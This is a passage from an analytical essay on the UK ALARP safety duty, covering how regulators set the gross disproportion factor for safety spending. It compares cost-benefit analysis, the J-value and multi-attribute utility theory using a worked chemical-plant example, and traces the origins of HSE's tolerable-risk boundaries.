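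All three analysts would now require the system. If accidents would kill people one at a time, societal risk would not arise and the analysts would disagree as before. Even where they agree, an inspector might struggle to insist on a measure that only the societal comparison supported, because HSE reports in its guidance on chemical sites that its policy is not to enforce reductions in risks that are "purely societally based".

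### The factor as a prompt for judgement

HSE could reply that nobody should be interpolating. HID offered its schedule as a basis "for exercising judgement" and wanted the whole assessment team to make that judgement together. Bowles wants the ratios to inform decisions about dams, not determine them. Goose disclaims any "underlying scientific truth" and offers a workable method for practitioners. On this view, a ratio of 4 for a risk in the middle of the band is a reason to examine the case more closely. The team might ask whether the operator has inflated the cost, whether the accident frequency is a cautious estimate, and whether there is a school downwind.

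This is a fair account of what the writers intended, and the factor is useful when read this way. A measure with a ratio below 1 is always required, and a ratio of 100 exceeds almost every proposed factor. Many real decisions probably fall at one of these extremes, where the shape of the curve doesn't matter.

But on this reply, a ratio between about 2 and 10 still does not decide the case. Two teams of inspectors could have identical files, follow HSE's guidance faithfully and reach opposite conclusions. Collective judgement resolves disagreement only within a team. Comparing past decisions could help the teams agree, but they would need a record of the factors used in those decisions. Regulators may have good reasons to keep this freedom, but those would be reasons for having an indeterminate rule.

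The reply also suits operators less well than inspectors, because operators bear the burden of proof. The operator of the example plant could defend 3.2 as a reasonable reading of HID's schedule, but an expert for the prosecution could defend 5.5 from the same schedule, and the court would have no legal authority on which figure to accept.

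## Attempts to derive the factor from economics

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would not help a court choose between factors of 3.2 and 5.5, because it supports neither. As Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) explain in *ALARP*, conventional analysis approves a safety improvement only if it costs no more than its benefits are worth, while gross disproportion can require measures that cost substantially more.

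At the example plant, the system costs £1,000 per resident and gives each one protection worth £250 over 25 years. If the operator instead paid each resident £300, the residents would be better off at the standard valuation and the operator would save £280,000. Anyone who wants F to be above 1 has to explain why the law should still require the system. The obvious explanation is that the VPF leaves something out, but a concern that the VPF already counts does not justify multiplying it.

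### What the VPF already counts

The VPF is based on what people would pay for a small cut in risk, so it reflects anything they dislike about the prospect of dying that affects how much they would pay. Jones-Lee and Spackman (2013) note in *The development of road and rail transport safety valuation* that the official figure also includes small allowances for lost output and medical costs.

According to Thomas and Waddington (2019), in *Fallacies in criticisms of the J-value*, the British figure comes from a 1997 survey of 167 people. The researchers described a road injury requiring two weeks in hospital and 18 months of recovery, and asked people what they would pay to avoid it and what compensation they would want for suffering it. They then asked how large a risk of death people would accept in a treatment that restored them to normal health within days. They combined the answers to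 calculate how much each person valued a lower risk of death.

The results varied widely. One version of the calculation gave a mean of £2.98 million, which fell to £1.26 million when the researchers removed two extreme answers, and a median of £460,000. The government settled on about £1 million. Using the untrimmed mean instead of the median raises the VPF by a factor of more than 6, which is as large as many proposed values of F.

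### A higher starting risk

HSE wants F to rise with the risk a person already faces. Economic theory does predict that people in greater danger will pay more for the same reduction in risk. In the standard model, a person's own VPF is:

VPF = [u(alive) − u(dead)] / [(1 − p)u′(alive) + p u′(dead)]

Here p is the person's chance of dying during the year, u(alive) is the value they place on living with their present wealth, and u(dead) is the value they place on dying and leaving it behind. The terms u′(alive) and u′(dead) are the value of one more pound in each case. The numerator is the loss from dying, and dividing it by the expected value of one more pound converts it into money.

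As p rises, a pound is worth less to the person because they are less likely to be alive to spend it. If money has no value after death, u′(dead) is zero and the VPF is proportional to 1/(1 − p). At a risk of 1 in 1,000, the limit of tolerable risk for workers, the VPF is about 0.1% higher than at no risk. At 1 in 10,000, the limit for the public, it is 0.01% higher. The VPF doubles only when the chance of dying reaches 1 in 2, and increases tenfold only at 9 in 10. If people also value what they leave to their heirs, the effect is normally smaller. The model therefore produces a factor, but it is almost exactly 1 for any risk HSE would tolerate.

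In surveys, the starting risk matters more than this. *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a report for HSE, describes focus groups in which 78 people chose between small increases in their risk of dying from two unnamed causes, knowing only their existing risk from each. The participants later made similar choices with the causes named, which let the researchers separate dread from the effect of the starting risk. People dreaded train accidents and fires in public places, but the low starting risk of these accidents offset the dread. The researchers recommended one VPF for all the accident types they had studied.

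This is weak support for a factor that rises with risk. The participants were comparing causes of death, not people who live near safer and more dangerous plants. The moderators had also introduced them to several ways of answering, including one that evens out the two risks. If the preference is real, the VPF may already include it. In 1982, the survey behind Britain's first VPF based on willingness to pay asked people about a car safety feature when the average risk of dying on the roads was 10 in 100,000 a year, which equals the intolerable boundary for the public. If people value safety more at high risk, a VPF measured at that boundary would be too high for residents who face a risk of 1 in 100,000, and their factor should be below 1.

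Another argument for a rising factor doesn't depend on what people would pay. In *The economic impact of ONR safety regulation*, a study by the consultancy NERA for the nuclear regulator, Radov, Spackman and Koenig (2016) think it reasonable to raise the factor as a risk approaches the intolerable limit, since the alternative is a sudden cut-off. This explains why F should rise but not why it should reach 10. Above the limit, the operator must reduce the risk whatever the cost, so any finite factor just below it leaves a jump. Removing the jump would require F to rise without bound.

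### Many deaths at once

The usual formula treats 100 deaths in one accident as no worse than 100 separate deaths. An analyst who disagrees can count an accident that kills N people as N^a deaths, with a above 1. This multiplies the benefit of preventing the accident by N^(a−1). For 100 deaths, the factor is 2.5 if a is 1.2 and 10 if a is 1.5. If one accident would kill all 400 people near the example plant, the factor is 3.3 or 20 for the same values of a. The operator would have to install the system if a exceeded about 1.23.

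This approach produces numbers in HSE's range, but they depend entirely on the exponent. British Rail once used a similar premium. From 1994 it valued preventing a death at £2 million where an accident could affect many people who had little control, or where the starting risk was high, and at about £715,000 otherwise. It based the higher figure on expert judgement. Jones-Lee and Spackman report a series of surveys that tested whether the public wanted such a premium.

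| Survey | People | Comparison | Relative value of preventing a death |
|---|---|---|---|
| London Underground, 1994 | 222 | Large Underground accidents against small ones | 0.79 |
| England and Wales, 1998 | 130 | Rail against road | 0.83 |
| London commuter area, 2000 | 150 | Rail against road | 1.00 |
| Rail safety, 2006 | 2,990 | Large train collision against an accident killing one passenger | 1.18 |

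In the Underground survey, 67% of people rejected the statement that 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents. The researchers first calculated a relative value of 0.98 by averaging people's ratios. They later dropped that method because it gives a misleading result when people disagree. If half the public values one kind of safety twice as much as another, and the rest hold the opposite view, the average ratio is 1.25, even though the two groups balance. Their revised method gives 0.79.

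The 2000 survey followed the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, which killed 31 people. Even then, only 23% of respondents wanted to give rail safety priority because of the danger of large accidents, up from 20% in 1998. The rail industry dropped its separate values in 2003.

The 2006 result shows a small premium. If that premium applied to an accident with ten deaths, the exponent would be about 1.07. Using the same exponent for the 400 residents gives a factor of 1.5, well below the factor of 4 at which the system would be required.

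However, none of these surveys asked about a disaster on that scale, and some of the Underground participants doubted that money could prevent large accidents, because their causes are unpredictable. Their answers may therefore understate how bad they thought such an accident would be. In a review for HSE that forms part of the Chilton report, Spackman also suggests that the scale of an accident may matter more to people when they think about public policy than when they think about their own safety.

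A disaster can also do damage that passengers' willingness to pay would not reflect, such as closing an industry or breaking up a community. An analyst can add these losses to the benefits directly. At the example plant, the system cuts the chance of the accident by 1 in 8,000 over 25 years. To raise the benefits from £100,000 to £400,000, the accident would have to cause £2.4 billion of other losses, on top of 400 deaths valued at £800 million. People can dispute whether losses that large are plausible, but that is a question about the accident's consequences rather than the choice of an exponent.

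Radov and colleagues report that HSE considered formulas that gave extra weight to large numbers of deaths, and that these formulas were widely criticised. Neither HSE nor the nuclear regulator has adopted one.

### Fairness to the people at risk

Residents near a chemical plant bear a risk while its owners and customers take most of the benefit. Cost-benefit analysis adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. The operator would otherwise ignore much of the harm it might do to its neighbours, which is a good reason to regulate it, but an F of 1 is enough to make it count that harm in full.

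Fairness gives a higher factor only if a pound of benefit to a resident counts for more than a pound of cost to whoever pays. If it counts for four times as much, F is 4. Economists often derive such weights from income, because an extra pound matters less to a richer person. How much less depends on a parameter called risk aversion, written ε. *Response to "Review of the J-value literature"* (Thomas and Jones, 2011) gives the Treasury's central figure for ε as 1.0 and its earlier figure as 1.5. If the people who pay have four times the residents' income, the weight is 4^ε, so F is 4 when ε is 1.0 and 8 when ε is 1.5.

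These factors depend on incomes, not on risk. If the operator passed the cost on to customers poorer than the residents, F would fall below 1. The VPF also already adjusts for income, because British public bodies use the same value for everyone on egalitarian grounds, even though richer people will pay more for safety. Adding an income weight would partly count the same concern twice.

Fairness could instead mean that residents have a right not to be put at risk. The relevant sum would then be the compensation they would accept for bearing the risk, rather than what they would pay to avoid it. In the 1997 survey, the mean compensation people wanted for the injury was about six times the mean amount they would pay. The researchers used both answers, and their method produced a value about twice the payment for a person whose answers matched the two means. Using compensation alone would therefore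 multiply the value by about three.

This is probably the closest the surveys come to supporting a number in HSE's range, but the result is fragile. Respondents were considering an injury that was certain to happen. For a tiny change in risk, standard theory predicts that the amount people would pay to avoid it and the compensation they would accept for it should be nearly equal. The factor would also be the same for every resident, however high or low the risk, so it cannot justify HSE's sliding scale.

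The 2006 rail survey also measured how the value people place on preventing a death changes with the victim's responsibility for the accident. Respondents valued preventing the death of an adult trespasser taking a shortcut at 0.41 of the value for a passenger behaving responsibly, to whom the rail industry already applied the standard VPF. The value was therefore below the standard figure for people at fault but no higher than it for the blameless passenger, whose position the plant's neighbours share.

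Another proposed justification for F is uncertainty about the risk estimate, which concerns how likely the harm is rather than how much people value avoiding it. In *Risk analysis and management. Basic concepts and principles*, Aven lists among the field's myths the idea that cost-benefit analysis can verify ALARP, and he wants analysts to look beyond expected values.

### The J-value

Philip Thomas, an engineer at the University of Bristol, would replace the VPF with the J-value (J for "judgement"), which he and colleagues introduced in 2006. J is the cost of a safety measure divided by the most that it would be reasonable to spend on it, given how much it lengthens people's lives. A measure is justified if J is 1 or less.

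The maximum comes from a life-quality index, which Thomas and Jones write as:

Q = G^(1−ε) × X

G is annual income, X is remaining life expectancy in years and ε is risk aversion. A safety measure raises X, but paying for it lowers G. The most it is reasonable to spend is the amount at which these two effects cancel. For small changes, the largest share of income worth giving up is the proportional gain in life expectancy divided by (1 − ε). If a measure lengthens remaining life by 0.01% and ε is 0.82, people should give up at most 0.056% of their income.

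Suppose the residents near the example plant have an average income of £30,000 and an average of 42 years left to live, and would pay through an equal cut in income over those years. Preventing 0.05 deaths then saves 2.1 years of life. Without discounting, the maximum reasonable cost is £30,000 × 2.1 / (1 − ε). Thomas and Jones put ε between 0.82 and 0.85. The lower value gives a maximum of £350,000 and a J of 1.14, so the operator may refuse the system. The higher value gives £420,000 and a J of 0.95, so the operator should install it. If the average income were £40,000, the operator should install the system at either value of ε.

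These limits are 3.5 and 4.2 times what the standard VPF would allow. The ratios come from a different valuation of life and change with age, although they resemble values of F. If the residents were all about 80 and had nine years left to live, the maximum would be less than £91,000 on either figure. HSE lets its assessment teams raise the disproportion factor where many elderly people live nearby, so for the same retirement village, HSE's method could raise the spending limit while this one lowers it.

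The J-value has a clear advantage for exposures that kill people decades later, such as those to radiation and asbestos, because it counts the years of life lost. Thomas and Jones point out that the VPF treats a death at 70, caused by an accident 30 years earlier, the same as an immediate death at 40.

HSE commissioned Michael Spackman, the NERA economist who co-wrote the transport history and the study for the nuclear regulator, to review the J-value method. The regulator's explanation, quoted by Niels Lind, an originator of the life-quality index, was that a nuclear licensee had proposed to use the J-value when allocating money for safety. Spackman's *Review of the J-value literature* concluded that the method could not sensibly rival established ways of valuing fatality risks. Income, life expectancy and choices between work and leisure are measurable, but deriving the value of safety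 from them requires strong assumptions about how people think and behave. Economists across government broadly supported the review's conclusion.

Thomas and Jones replied that the assumptions had all been published and that the data were open to testing. They also accused Spackman of inconsistency. Spackman had questioned the principle of valuing a prevented death by the life a person has left, yet in 2007 Spackman, Jones-Lee and a colleague had recommended to HSE a model in which the VPF depends on remaining life. The charge somewhat weakens Spackman's objection to the principle, but it does not answer the complaint that choices about work are a poor guide to what people would pay for safety.

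The two sides also disagreed about ε. Spackman favoured 1.5 or a little more, while Thomas and Jones defended their range as within 20% of the Treasury's 1.0. That comparison is misleading, because the formula depends on how far ε is below 1. At 0.95, the maximum for the example plant rises to £1.26 million. At 1.0, income drops out of the index and there is no maximum. At 1.5, extra income would lower the quality of life. Users of the formula therefore cannot adopt 1.0 or 1.5 and have to rely on the estimates made for the J-value itself.

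Thomas and Waddington later argued in turn that the 1997 survey gave the VPF no valid basis. The survey included a consistency check that used a second, milder injury as an extra step. This check initially produced values about eight times as high as the main method did. Jones-Lee and Spackman call the result disappointing, but note that removing 15 extreme answers reduced the gap to 60% or 70%. The discrepancy is a serious weakness in the VPF, but it is not evidence that the J-value is right.

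In a 2017 criticism that Thomas and Waddington quote, Jones-Lee and Susan Chilton imagine a 40-year-old who can halve the risk of dying either this year or in the year after turning 80. The later option adds about six times as much life expectancy because the risk at 80 is much higher. Jones-Lee and Chilton object that the J-value treats equal gains in life expectancy the same, however they arise. Thomas and Waddington answer that removing a much larger risk would cost much more, and that for reductions of equal size the J-value favours acting now. Even if both replies are true, they do not settle the objection, which is about how much people value the benefit, not what it costs.

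Each side has spent years developing the method it defends. Even if Thomas's side is right, the J-value does not account for the word "gross", because it sets the limit where benefits match costs, just as an F of 1 does. If the law requires gross disproportion, a court would still have to decide how far above 1 J must be before an operator can refuse a safety measure.

### NERA's advice to the nuclear regulator

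Radov and colleagues looked for cases where the factor had been used in practice and found only one. It used a factor of 10, apparently because the hazard was large. Few of the people they interviewed knew of the scale from 2 to 10.

They suggest that the factors may stand for harms missing from the calculation, such as the effect of a major accident on the nuclear industry and on energy policy. They accept that such harms deserve weight, but think a multiplier "risks appearing arbitrary". Other public services would use cautious standards and explain case by case why a particular hazard needs more. They also argue that even a factor of 2 would be poor practice elsewhere for a low and well-understood risk, especially where the same public money could save lives another way. They later allow that a factor of 2 may be appropriate when the risk is uncertain, but doubt that anyone would call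 it "gross".

In 2006 the government told a House of Lords committee that gross disproportion was justified partly because people value protection against some risks more than others. That is a reason to use a different value of preventing a fatality (VPF) for different risks. HSE uses one VPF for everything except cancer, and the research it commissioned supported a single value for the accidents studied. If the public places no extra value on preventing deaths in these accidents, the government's argument cannot justify applying F to them.

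Radov and colleagues also ask what Lord Justice Asquith was comparing costs with in 1949, when Britain had no formal value for preventing a death. Jones-Lee and Spackman cite Reynolds's 1956 estimate of the cost of a road death, which counted only lost output and direct costs. It was £2,000 in 1952 prices, or about £41,000 in 2011 prices. Jones-Lee and Spackman calculate that today's values are about 40 times as high in real terms as those of the 1950s. A measure whose cost equals its benefits today would have looked grossly disproportionate then. On this argument, the rise in the VPF has already provided the extra safety that requiring gross disproportion once did.

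The argument is suggestive, but Radov and colleagues concede that nobody knows what value, if any, Asquith had in mind. A judge who thought a miner's life was worth far more than his lost wages could still have meant the "gross" disproportion to apply on top of that higher value.

Jones-Lee and Spackman would require a rail safety measure only if its benefits exceed its costs, but they leave room for judgement about the result. Radov and colleagues prefer "proportionate" spending that takes account of every relevant benefit to society, and expect it usually to produce outcomes much like the present ones. That prediction holds only if the omitted harms are about as large as the factors now imply. At the example plant, an inspector who wanted the system would have to identify another £300,000 of benefits, and the operator could challenge each item. They could still disagree about whether a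 benefit with no agreed price, such as public confidence in the industry, is worth enough to make up the difference.

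## Cost-benefit and multi-attribute readings of the same duty

Multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT), a method from decision analysis, scores each option on several objectives, weights the scores by the decision maker's judgements and adds them up. Public confidence can be one of the objectives, so an inspector who thinks the safety system would improve it can count that benefit even if they cannot put a price on it. But an operator can rely on MAUT only if the ALARP duty allows a comparison that is not in money.

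### Money, time or trouble

Lord Justice Asquith did not specify the units for weighing "money, time or trouble" against risk. HSE tells inspectors that duty holders normally express the sacrifice in money, which allows exceptions. In its short guide to ALARP, HSE mentions cost-benefit analysis as only one of the "formal decision making techniques" that suit complex cases.

Most time and trouble is easy to price because it consists of staff hours or lost production, but some is hard to price. The UK Ministry of Defence (2019) counts "the loss of defence capability" as part of the cost of reducing a risk. If a modification would keep a warship in dock for six months, the ministry has no market price for the ship's absence.

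"Trouble" can also cover difficulties other than a shortage of money. Under ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, a 2025 guide for nuclear inspectors, ability to pay is irrelevant, as it is for HSE. But difficulties with priorities, or with having the means to carry out a measure, can sometimes count as time or trouble. A company might therefore argue that its few qualified engineers are busy with more urgent safety work.

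ONR calls the ALARP test "primarily a qualitative one" and does not expect a cost-benefit analysis in most cases. Staff at CPUC, California's utilities regulator, by contrast, thought ALARP would "lessen the reliance on subjective and qualitative judgment", and they made cost-benefit analysis central to it.

ONR's guide allows both methods. One appendix covers CBA, and another, on choosing between designs, recommends "weighted safety and performance criteria", which is close to MAUT. ONR does not tell inspectors which to follow if the two disagree. The UK government's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT* also rules out neither method, since its first principle is an "open-minded and flexible approach" to how a nuclear company demonstrates ALARP.

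### How multi-attribute analysis works

In *A comparison of CBA and MAUT for ALARP decision-making*, French, Atherton and Bedford (1999) compare cost-benefit analysis (CBA) with multi-attribute utility theory (MAUT). They published a longer treatment in 2005, *Supporting ALARP decision-making by Cost Benefit Analysis and Multi-Attribute Utility Theory*. CBA covers effects that have a price or that economists can price, and trades them off at those prices. MAUT can include any effect that the decision maker can score, and the decision maker sets the trade-off rates.

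The Environment Agency, which regulates water pollution in England, once used a simplified version of multi-attribute analysis to review more than 900 schemes for cleaner rivers in nine months. As Hope and Palmer (2001) explain in *Assessing water quality improvement schemes*, the analyst first chooses attributes, the effects that matter to the decision. The Agency's ten attributes were scheme cost and nine benefits, including angling and nature conservation.

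The analyst then scores each option on every attribute, for example from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The scores have to measure value, so two schemes that score 0.5 must together be worth exactly as much as one that scores 1. Hope and Palmer doubted that the Agency's scores met this condition. A scheme could get half marks for informal recreation by slightly improving a long, accessible stretch of river or by greatly improving a shorter, less accessible one, and nobody could be sure that the two were equally valuable.

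The decision maker then sets swing weights by imagining an option that scores worst on every attribute and choosing the attribute they would most like to swing from worst to best. That attribute gets the largest weight, and the others get weights in proportion to how much their own swings matter. Each weight therefore depends on the range of outcomes being considered, so the decision maker cannot sensibly weight safety against cost without knowing how many deaths and how many pounds are at stake.

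People's weights also depend on how the analyst asks for them. The review *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA) Models in Health Technology Assessment of Orphan Drugs* includes an experiment in which Fedyaeva and colleagues interviewed 25 Russian healthcare decision makers twice, a week apart, about the importance of ten criteria. The criteria ranked differently when people rated each one separately than when they gave swing weights.

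Finally, the analyst multiplies each score by its weight, adds the results, and varies the weights and scores to see whether the same option still ranks first. Adding is valid only if the decision maker's trade-off between any two attributes does not depend on the levels of the others. This condition would not hold for an operator who would pay more to prevent the same deaths in a town already alarmed about the plant. Hope and Palmer note that analysts often assume the condition without testing it, and that CBA always adds, because it converts everything to money.

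### Scoring the example plant

Suppose a team assesses the £400,000 safety system on three attributes: deaths prevented, public concern and cost. There are only two options, so one scores 1 and the other 0 on each attribute.

| Attribute | Weight | Install the system | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| Public concern | 0.25 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.60 | 0.40 |

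The system scores 0.60 and doing nothing scores 0.40. If the team removes public concern and rescales the other weights to add up to 1, deaths prevented gets 0.35 / 0.75, or about 0.47, and cost gets about 0.53, so doing nothing scores higher. A sensitivity test shows that if the other two weights keep the same proportions, public concern needs a weight of only just over 0.0625 for the system to score higher.

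HSE would probably exclude most of this attribute. It tells inspectors that a duty holder generally has to consider only societal risk, because HSE accounts for other public concerns when it develops the regulatory framework. If one accident could kill all 400 residents, the team could give some weight to the scale of the disaster, and a weight of 0.07 would be enough. If accidents would kill people one at a time, the team would normally have to drop the attribute, and the operator could refuse the system. But HSE concedes that the courts have given no guidance on whether societal concerns affect what is grossly disproportionate, so the result depends on an unsettled point of law.

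The weights also contain a hidden value for preventing a death. The full swing in cost is £400,000 and has a weight of 0.40. If the cost score is proportional to the money spent, a weight of 0.35 is worth £350,000. The team is therefore willing to pay £350,000 to prevent 0.05 deaths, or £7 million per death. That is 3.5 times the standard VPF of £2 million. More generally, for deaths and cost alone:

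F = disproportion ratio × (weight on deaths / weight on cost)

Here F is 4 × 0.35 / 0.40 = 3.5, so a system with a ratio of 4 narrowly loses. Public concern adds £250,000 to what the team would spend, bringing the total to £600,000, which is six times the value of the deaths prevented.

Under MAUT, the two engineers who disagreed about F would disagree about the weights instead, so the method would not resolve their disagreement. With public concern left out, an F of 3 corresponds to weights of 0.43 on deaths and 0.57 on cost, while an F of 10 corresponds to 0.71 and 0.29.

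Reusing old weights after the range of options changes can change F by accident. Suppose the team adds a third option, a £1 million system that would eliminate the risk and prevent 0.1 deaths. The range of costs is now £1 million, and the range of deaths prevented doubles to 0.1. If the team keeps its old weights, it will value preventing 0.1 deaths at £875,000, or £8.75 million per death, although nobody has changed their mind about safety. The team has to elicit the weights again whenever either range changes.

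### Where each method fits the duty badly

CBA is hard to apply to sacrifices and benefits that have no agreed price, and F has to come from outside the method. Both regulators also refuse to let CBA decide a case by itself, and Aven wants analysts to look beyond its expected values. Abrahamsen, Selvik and Abrahamsen (2017), in *A note on the layered approach for implementing ALARP*, discuss a procedure that moves from a crude analysis to a more detailed one and then to an assessment of other issues, including uncertainties. An operator could then install a measure that the calculation did not support. But Aven (2017), in *On some foundational issues related to cost-benefit and risk*, accepts that the argument for going beyond expected values "is not straightforward".

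MAUT can include unpriced effects, but it has no obvious way to represent "gross" disproportion. When the team left out public concern, the system lost by 0.47 to 0.53. The cost outweighed the benefit by a factor of only 1.14, which hardly seems grossly disproportionate. If the weights represent what the deaths and the money are worth, the operator should have to install the system despite its lower score. If the team has already given safety extra weight to satisfy the law, the operator can refuse. Two teams could report identical weights and mean different things by them, so an inspector would have to find out what each team meant.

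A similar problem arises when several measures are available. Suppose the operator has room for either the £400,000 system, which would prevent 0.05 deaths, or a £50,000 alarm, which would prevent 0.04. A team that values each death prevented at £10 million would prefer the alarm, whose benefits exceed its cost by £350,000, compared with £100,000 for the system. But HSE compares each option with the present situation and requires the one with the lowest remaining risk, unless its cost is grossly disproportionate. A value of £10 million implies an F of 5, so the system's cost is not grossly disproportionate and the operator must choose it over the alarm. Ordinary CBA would also prefer the alarm, because it too selects the option with the best balance of effects rather than the safest one below a limit on cost.

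The weight on cost could also let the operator's ability to pay affect the result, which HSE excludes. Losing £400,000 may matter more to a struggling company than to a rich competitor, and MAUT would then give cost a larger weight for the struggling company. CBA avoids this because a pound counts the same whoever spends it. A team using MAUT could avoid it too by ignoring the operator's finances when it sets the weight, but then the weight would no longer describe the operator's own preferences.

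MAUT has an advantage in representing HSE's view that the disproportion should increase with the risk. The team can add an attribute for the risk to the most exposed resident and let its score fall more steeply as that risk approaches the intolerable boundary, whereas a CBA needs a separate multiplier, F. But the team still has to choose how steeply the score falls, just as the analyst has to choose how F rises with the risk.

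### Trade-offs instead of fixed limits

Jørn Vatn, a Norwegian safety researcher, wanted the offshore oil industry to rely more on decision analysis of this kind. Norwegian rules required each operator to set acceptance criteria, which are limits on the probability of particular accidents, and to reduce any estimated probability that exceeded its limit. Vatn's *A discussion of the acceptable risk problem* argues that the industry paid too much attention to these limits and too little to the trade-offs that remain once risks are below them. Companies often set the limits rather arbitrarily, and having many separate limits makes it harder to find the best overall set of measures.

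Vatn follows Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, who argued in 1981 that no risk is acceptable in itself. People accept a decision that involves risk for its benefits, so the same risk can be worth taking in one case and not in another, which a fixed limit cannot reflect. Vatn would keep a few limits as constraints and then choose the measures with the highest expected utility, the average score of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

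Vatn gives the example of an old installation that its owner will scrap or sell within two years. A CBA would probably reject a safety measure there because it would have so little time to save lives, which seems unfair to the people working there. If the example plant had only two years left, the system would prevent 0.004 deaths, worth £8,000, and its disproportion ratio would be 50. Yet each resident would face the same annual risk as before. With decision analysis, the owner could add an attribute for the deaths expected among the most exposed people and give it extra weight.

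This shows that the method is flexible but depends heavily on the person using it. Vatn lets decision makers add any attributes that describe their preferences, so an owner who cared less about fairness could leave this one out. ALARP does not necessarily require the attribute either. HSE allows for an old plant's short remaining life, and ONR may do so too if the closing date is irrevocably fixed, typically within ten years. A fixed limit would at least protect the workers from an owner who preferred to spend the money elsewhere.

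### Who supplies the values

An economist can object that MAUT lets the wrong people set the value of safety. In Vatn's paper, the decision makers are an oil company's managers, who set the weight on cost and so decide how much of their company's money to spend on protecting other people. The VPF has defects, but it is based on the public's preferences.

Vatn recognises the conflict and suggests that managers could weight deaths by people's own willingness to pay. Vatn leaves open whether this would make the two points of view coincide, but it would at least narrow the range of answers. Vatn cites a survey in which the value of preventing a death varied between projects from $1 million to $10 million, the same tenfold range as between an F of 1 and an F of 10.

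The objection is strong when a company chooses the weights alone, but MAUT does not require that. The Environment Agency collected several sets of weights from regional focus groups and did not force the participants to agree. It then sorted the river schemes into three lists:

- schemes whose benefits exceeded their costs whichever participant's weights it used
- schemes that passed on some participants' weights and failed on others'
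- schemes that failed on everyone's weights.

Hope and Palmer thought this information was potentially very powerful, because a scheme on the first list was worth having whatever the participants disagreed about. The middle list shows which decisions depend on values rather than facts. The Agency could send its recommendations to a minister for a final decision, but the operator of a chemical plant has to make its own decision and may later have to defend it in court.

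These lists suggest a way to give "gross" a meaning in MAUT. An operator could refuse a measure only if it failed on every reasonable set of weights. That would fit the burden of proof and favour safety without a separate multiplier. But someone would have to decide which sets of weights were reasonable. If one of those sets valued preventing a death at £20 million, the rule would require any measure with a ratio below 10, as an F of 10 does.

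CBA does not leave the decision to the people at risk either. Their preferences may set the VPF, but a regulator or an operator has to choose the disproportion factor F, and that choice affects the answer as much as a manager's choice of weights does. The economist's objection therefore applies to the usual method of calculating gross disproportion as well as to MAUT.

The two readings are compatible in principle in how they compare effects. If the team leaves out public concern and gives deaths a weight of 0.2 and cost a weight of 0.8, MAUT exactly reproduces a CBA with an F of 1. Decision analysis can also work in money. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Alan Turing Institute and HSE, assigns a cost to failure when it uses decision analysis to judge whether a machine-learning model is safe enough to inspect X-ray images of welds. Vatn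 prefers decision analysis partly because it does not state a value of life. MAUT still implies one, though less conspicuously than CBA. One of the studies Vatn quotes, for example, equates one public death with $4 million of construction costs.

The two readings conflict mainly over who supplies the values and which effects count. Asquith's wording settles neither question. HSE's guidance partly settles the second by excluding ability to pay and most public concern, but neither HSE nor ONR specifies whose weights an operator should use. CBA with a standard VPF protects better against inconsistency than multi-attribute analysis, because two companies cannot value their neighbours' lives differently.

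HSE lets duty holders decide how to demonstrate that a risk is ALARP. The operator of the example plant could therefore refuse the system based on a MAUT analysis that leaves out public concern, while an inspector with the same facts could require it based on a CBA with an F of 5.

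## Where the upper and lower boundaries come from

An inspector may defend an F of 5 for the example plant by pointing to where its risk lies between HSE's two boundaries for the public, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. Several scales engineers have proposed for F use these figures as fixed points, so anything arbitrary in the boundaries carries over to F.

### From one inquiry to every industry

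Sir Frank Layfield, who led the Sizewell B inquiry, recommended that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk from nuclear power stations, and wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". HSE first published the guidelines in February 1988 and later revised them. In the revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), tolerating a risk means being willing to live with it for some benefit, while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible.

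The upper boundary for workers, 1 in 1,000 a year, has the most evidence behind it. HSE looked at the riskier jobs in risky industries, such as mining at the face, roofing and offshore oil work, and concluded that about 1 in 1,000 was the most that any substantial group of workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced more. HSE admitted that gaps in the statistics made these risks hard to estimate.

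This is evidence of the risk workers faced, not necessarily the risk they accepted. A roofer may not know the figure, or may have no safer job to go to. The comparison also goes out of date. In 1992 HSE put the average risk in metal manufacturing and mineral extraction at roughly 1 in 4,000. By 1999/2000 the rate in mining and quarrying, a slightly different group, was about 1 in 15,000, but HSE did not change the boundary. Lewis (2007), in *Risk Criteria*, a paper from the consultancy Risktec, calls 1 in 1,000 "quite lenient" for the oil and gas industry. A person would run the same risk by making 116 hang-gliding flights in a year.

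HSE set the limit for the public by dividing the workers' figure by ten. It thought the public's limit should clearly be at least that much lower, and noted that the result happened to equal the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. That match gives the figure little support, because HSE observed in the same document that people expect the risks others impose on them to be far smaller than those they choose.

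Michael Barnes, the barrister who led a later inquiry into a new power station at Hinkley Point, proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE interpreted this as applying only to that station. It kept 1 in 10,000 for large industrial plants in general and adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that a new station could broadly achieve it. The benchmark therefore partly reflects what engineers can build. Barnes also suggested that the average risk to a plant's workers should not exceed 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard because the average depends on whether the operator counts contractors and staff who do not work with radiation.

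HSE based the lower boundary, 1 in a million, on how people behave. This is about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, and HSE argued that it does not worry people or make them change what they do, provided that they get some benefit and take proper precautions. HSE also noted that the risk of dying on the roads, which was a hundred times higher and amounted to more than 5,000 deaths a year, made people cautious but did not stop them using the roads. These comparisons support a low boundary but not 1 in a million in particular, because HSE had no evidence of where between the two risks people start to take notice.

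*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended the same figures to all industries in 2001. By then HSE was explaining the upper limits differently, saying they came from the activities that are hardest to control and from international agreements. For the lower boundary, it said that a person's total risk of death averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime, so an additional risk of 1 in a million a year increases it by only a ten-thousandth. A risk of 1 in 100,000 would increase it by a thousandth, which is also small.

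HSE also changed what the lower boundary meant. In 1992 it thought that once a risk was below 1 in a million, it would not be reasonable to consider further improvements that cost anything. By 2001 it accepted that the ALARP duty continues below the boundary.

### Objections to the boundaries

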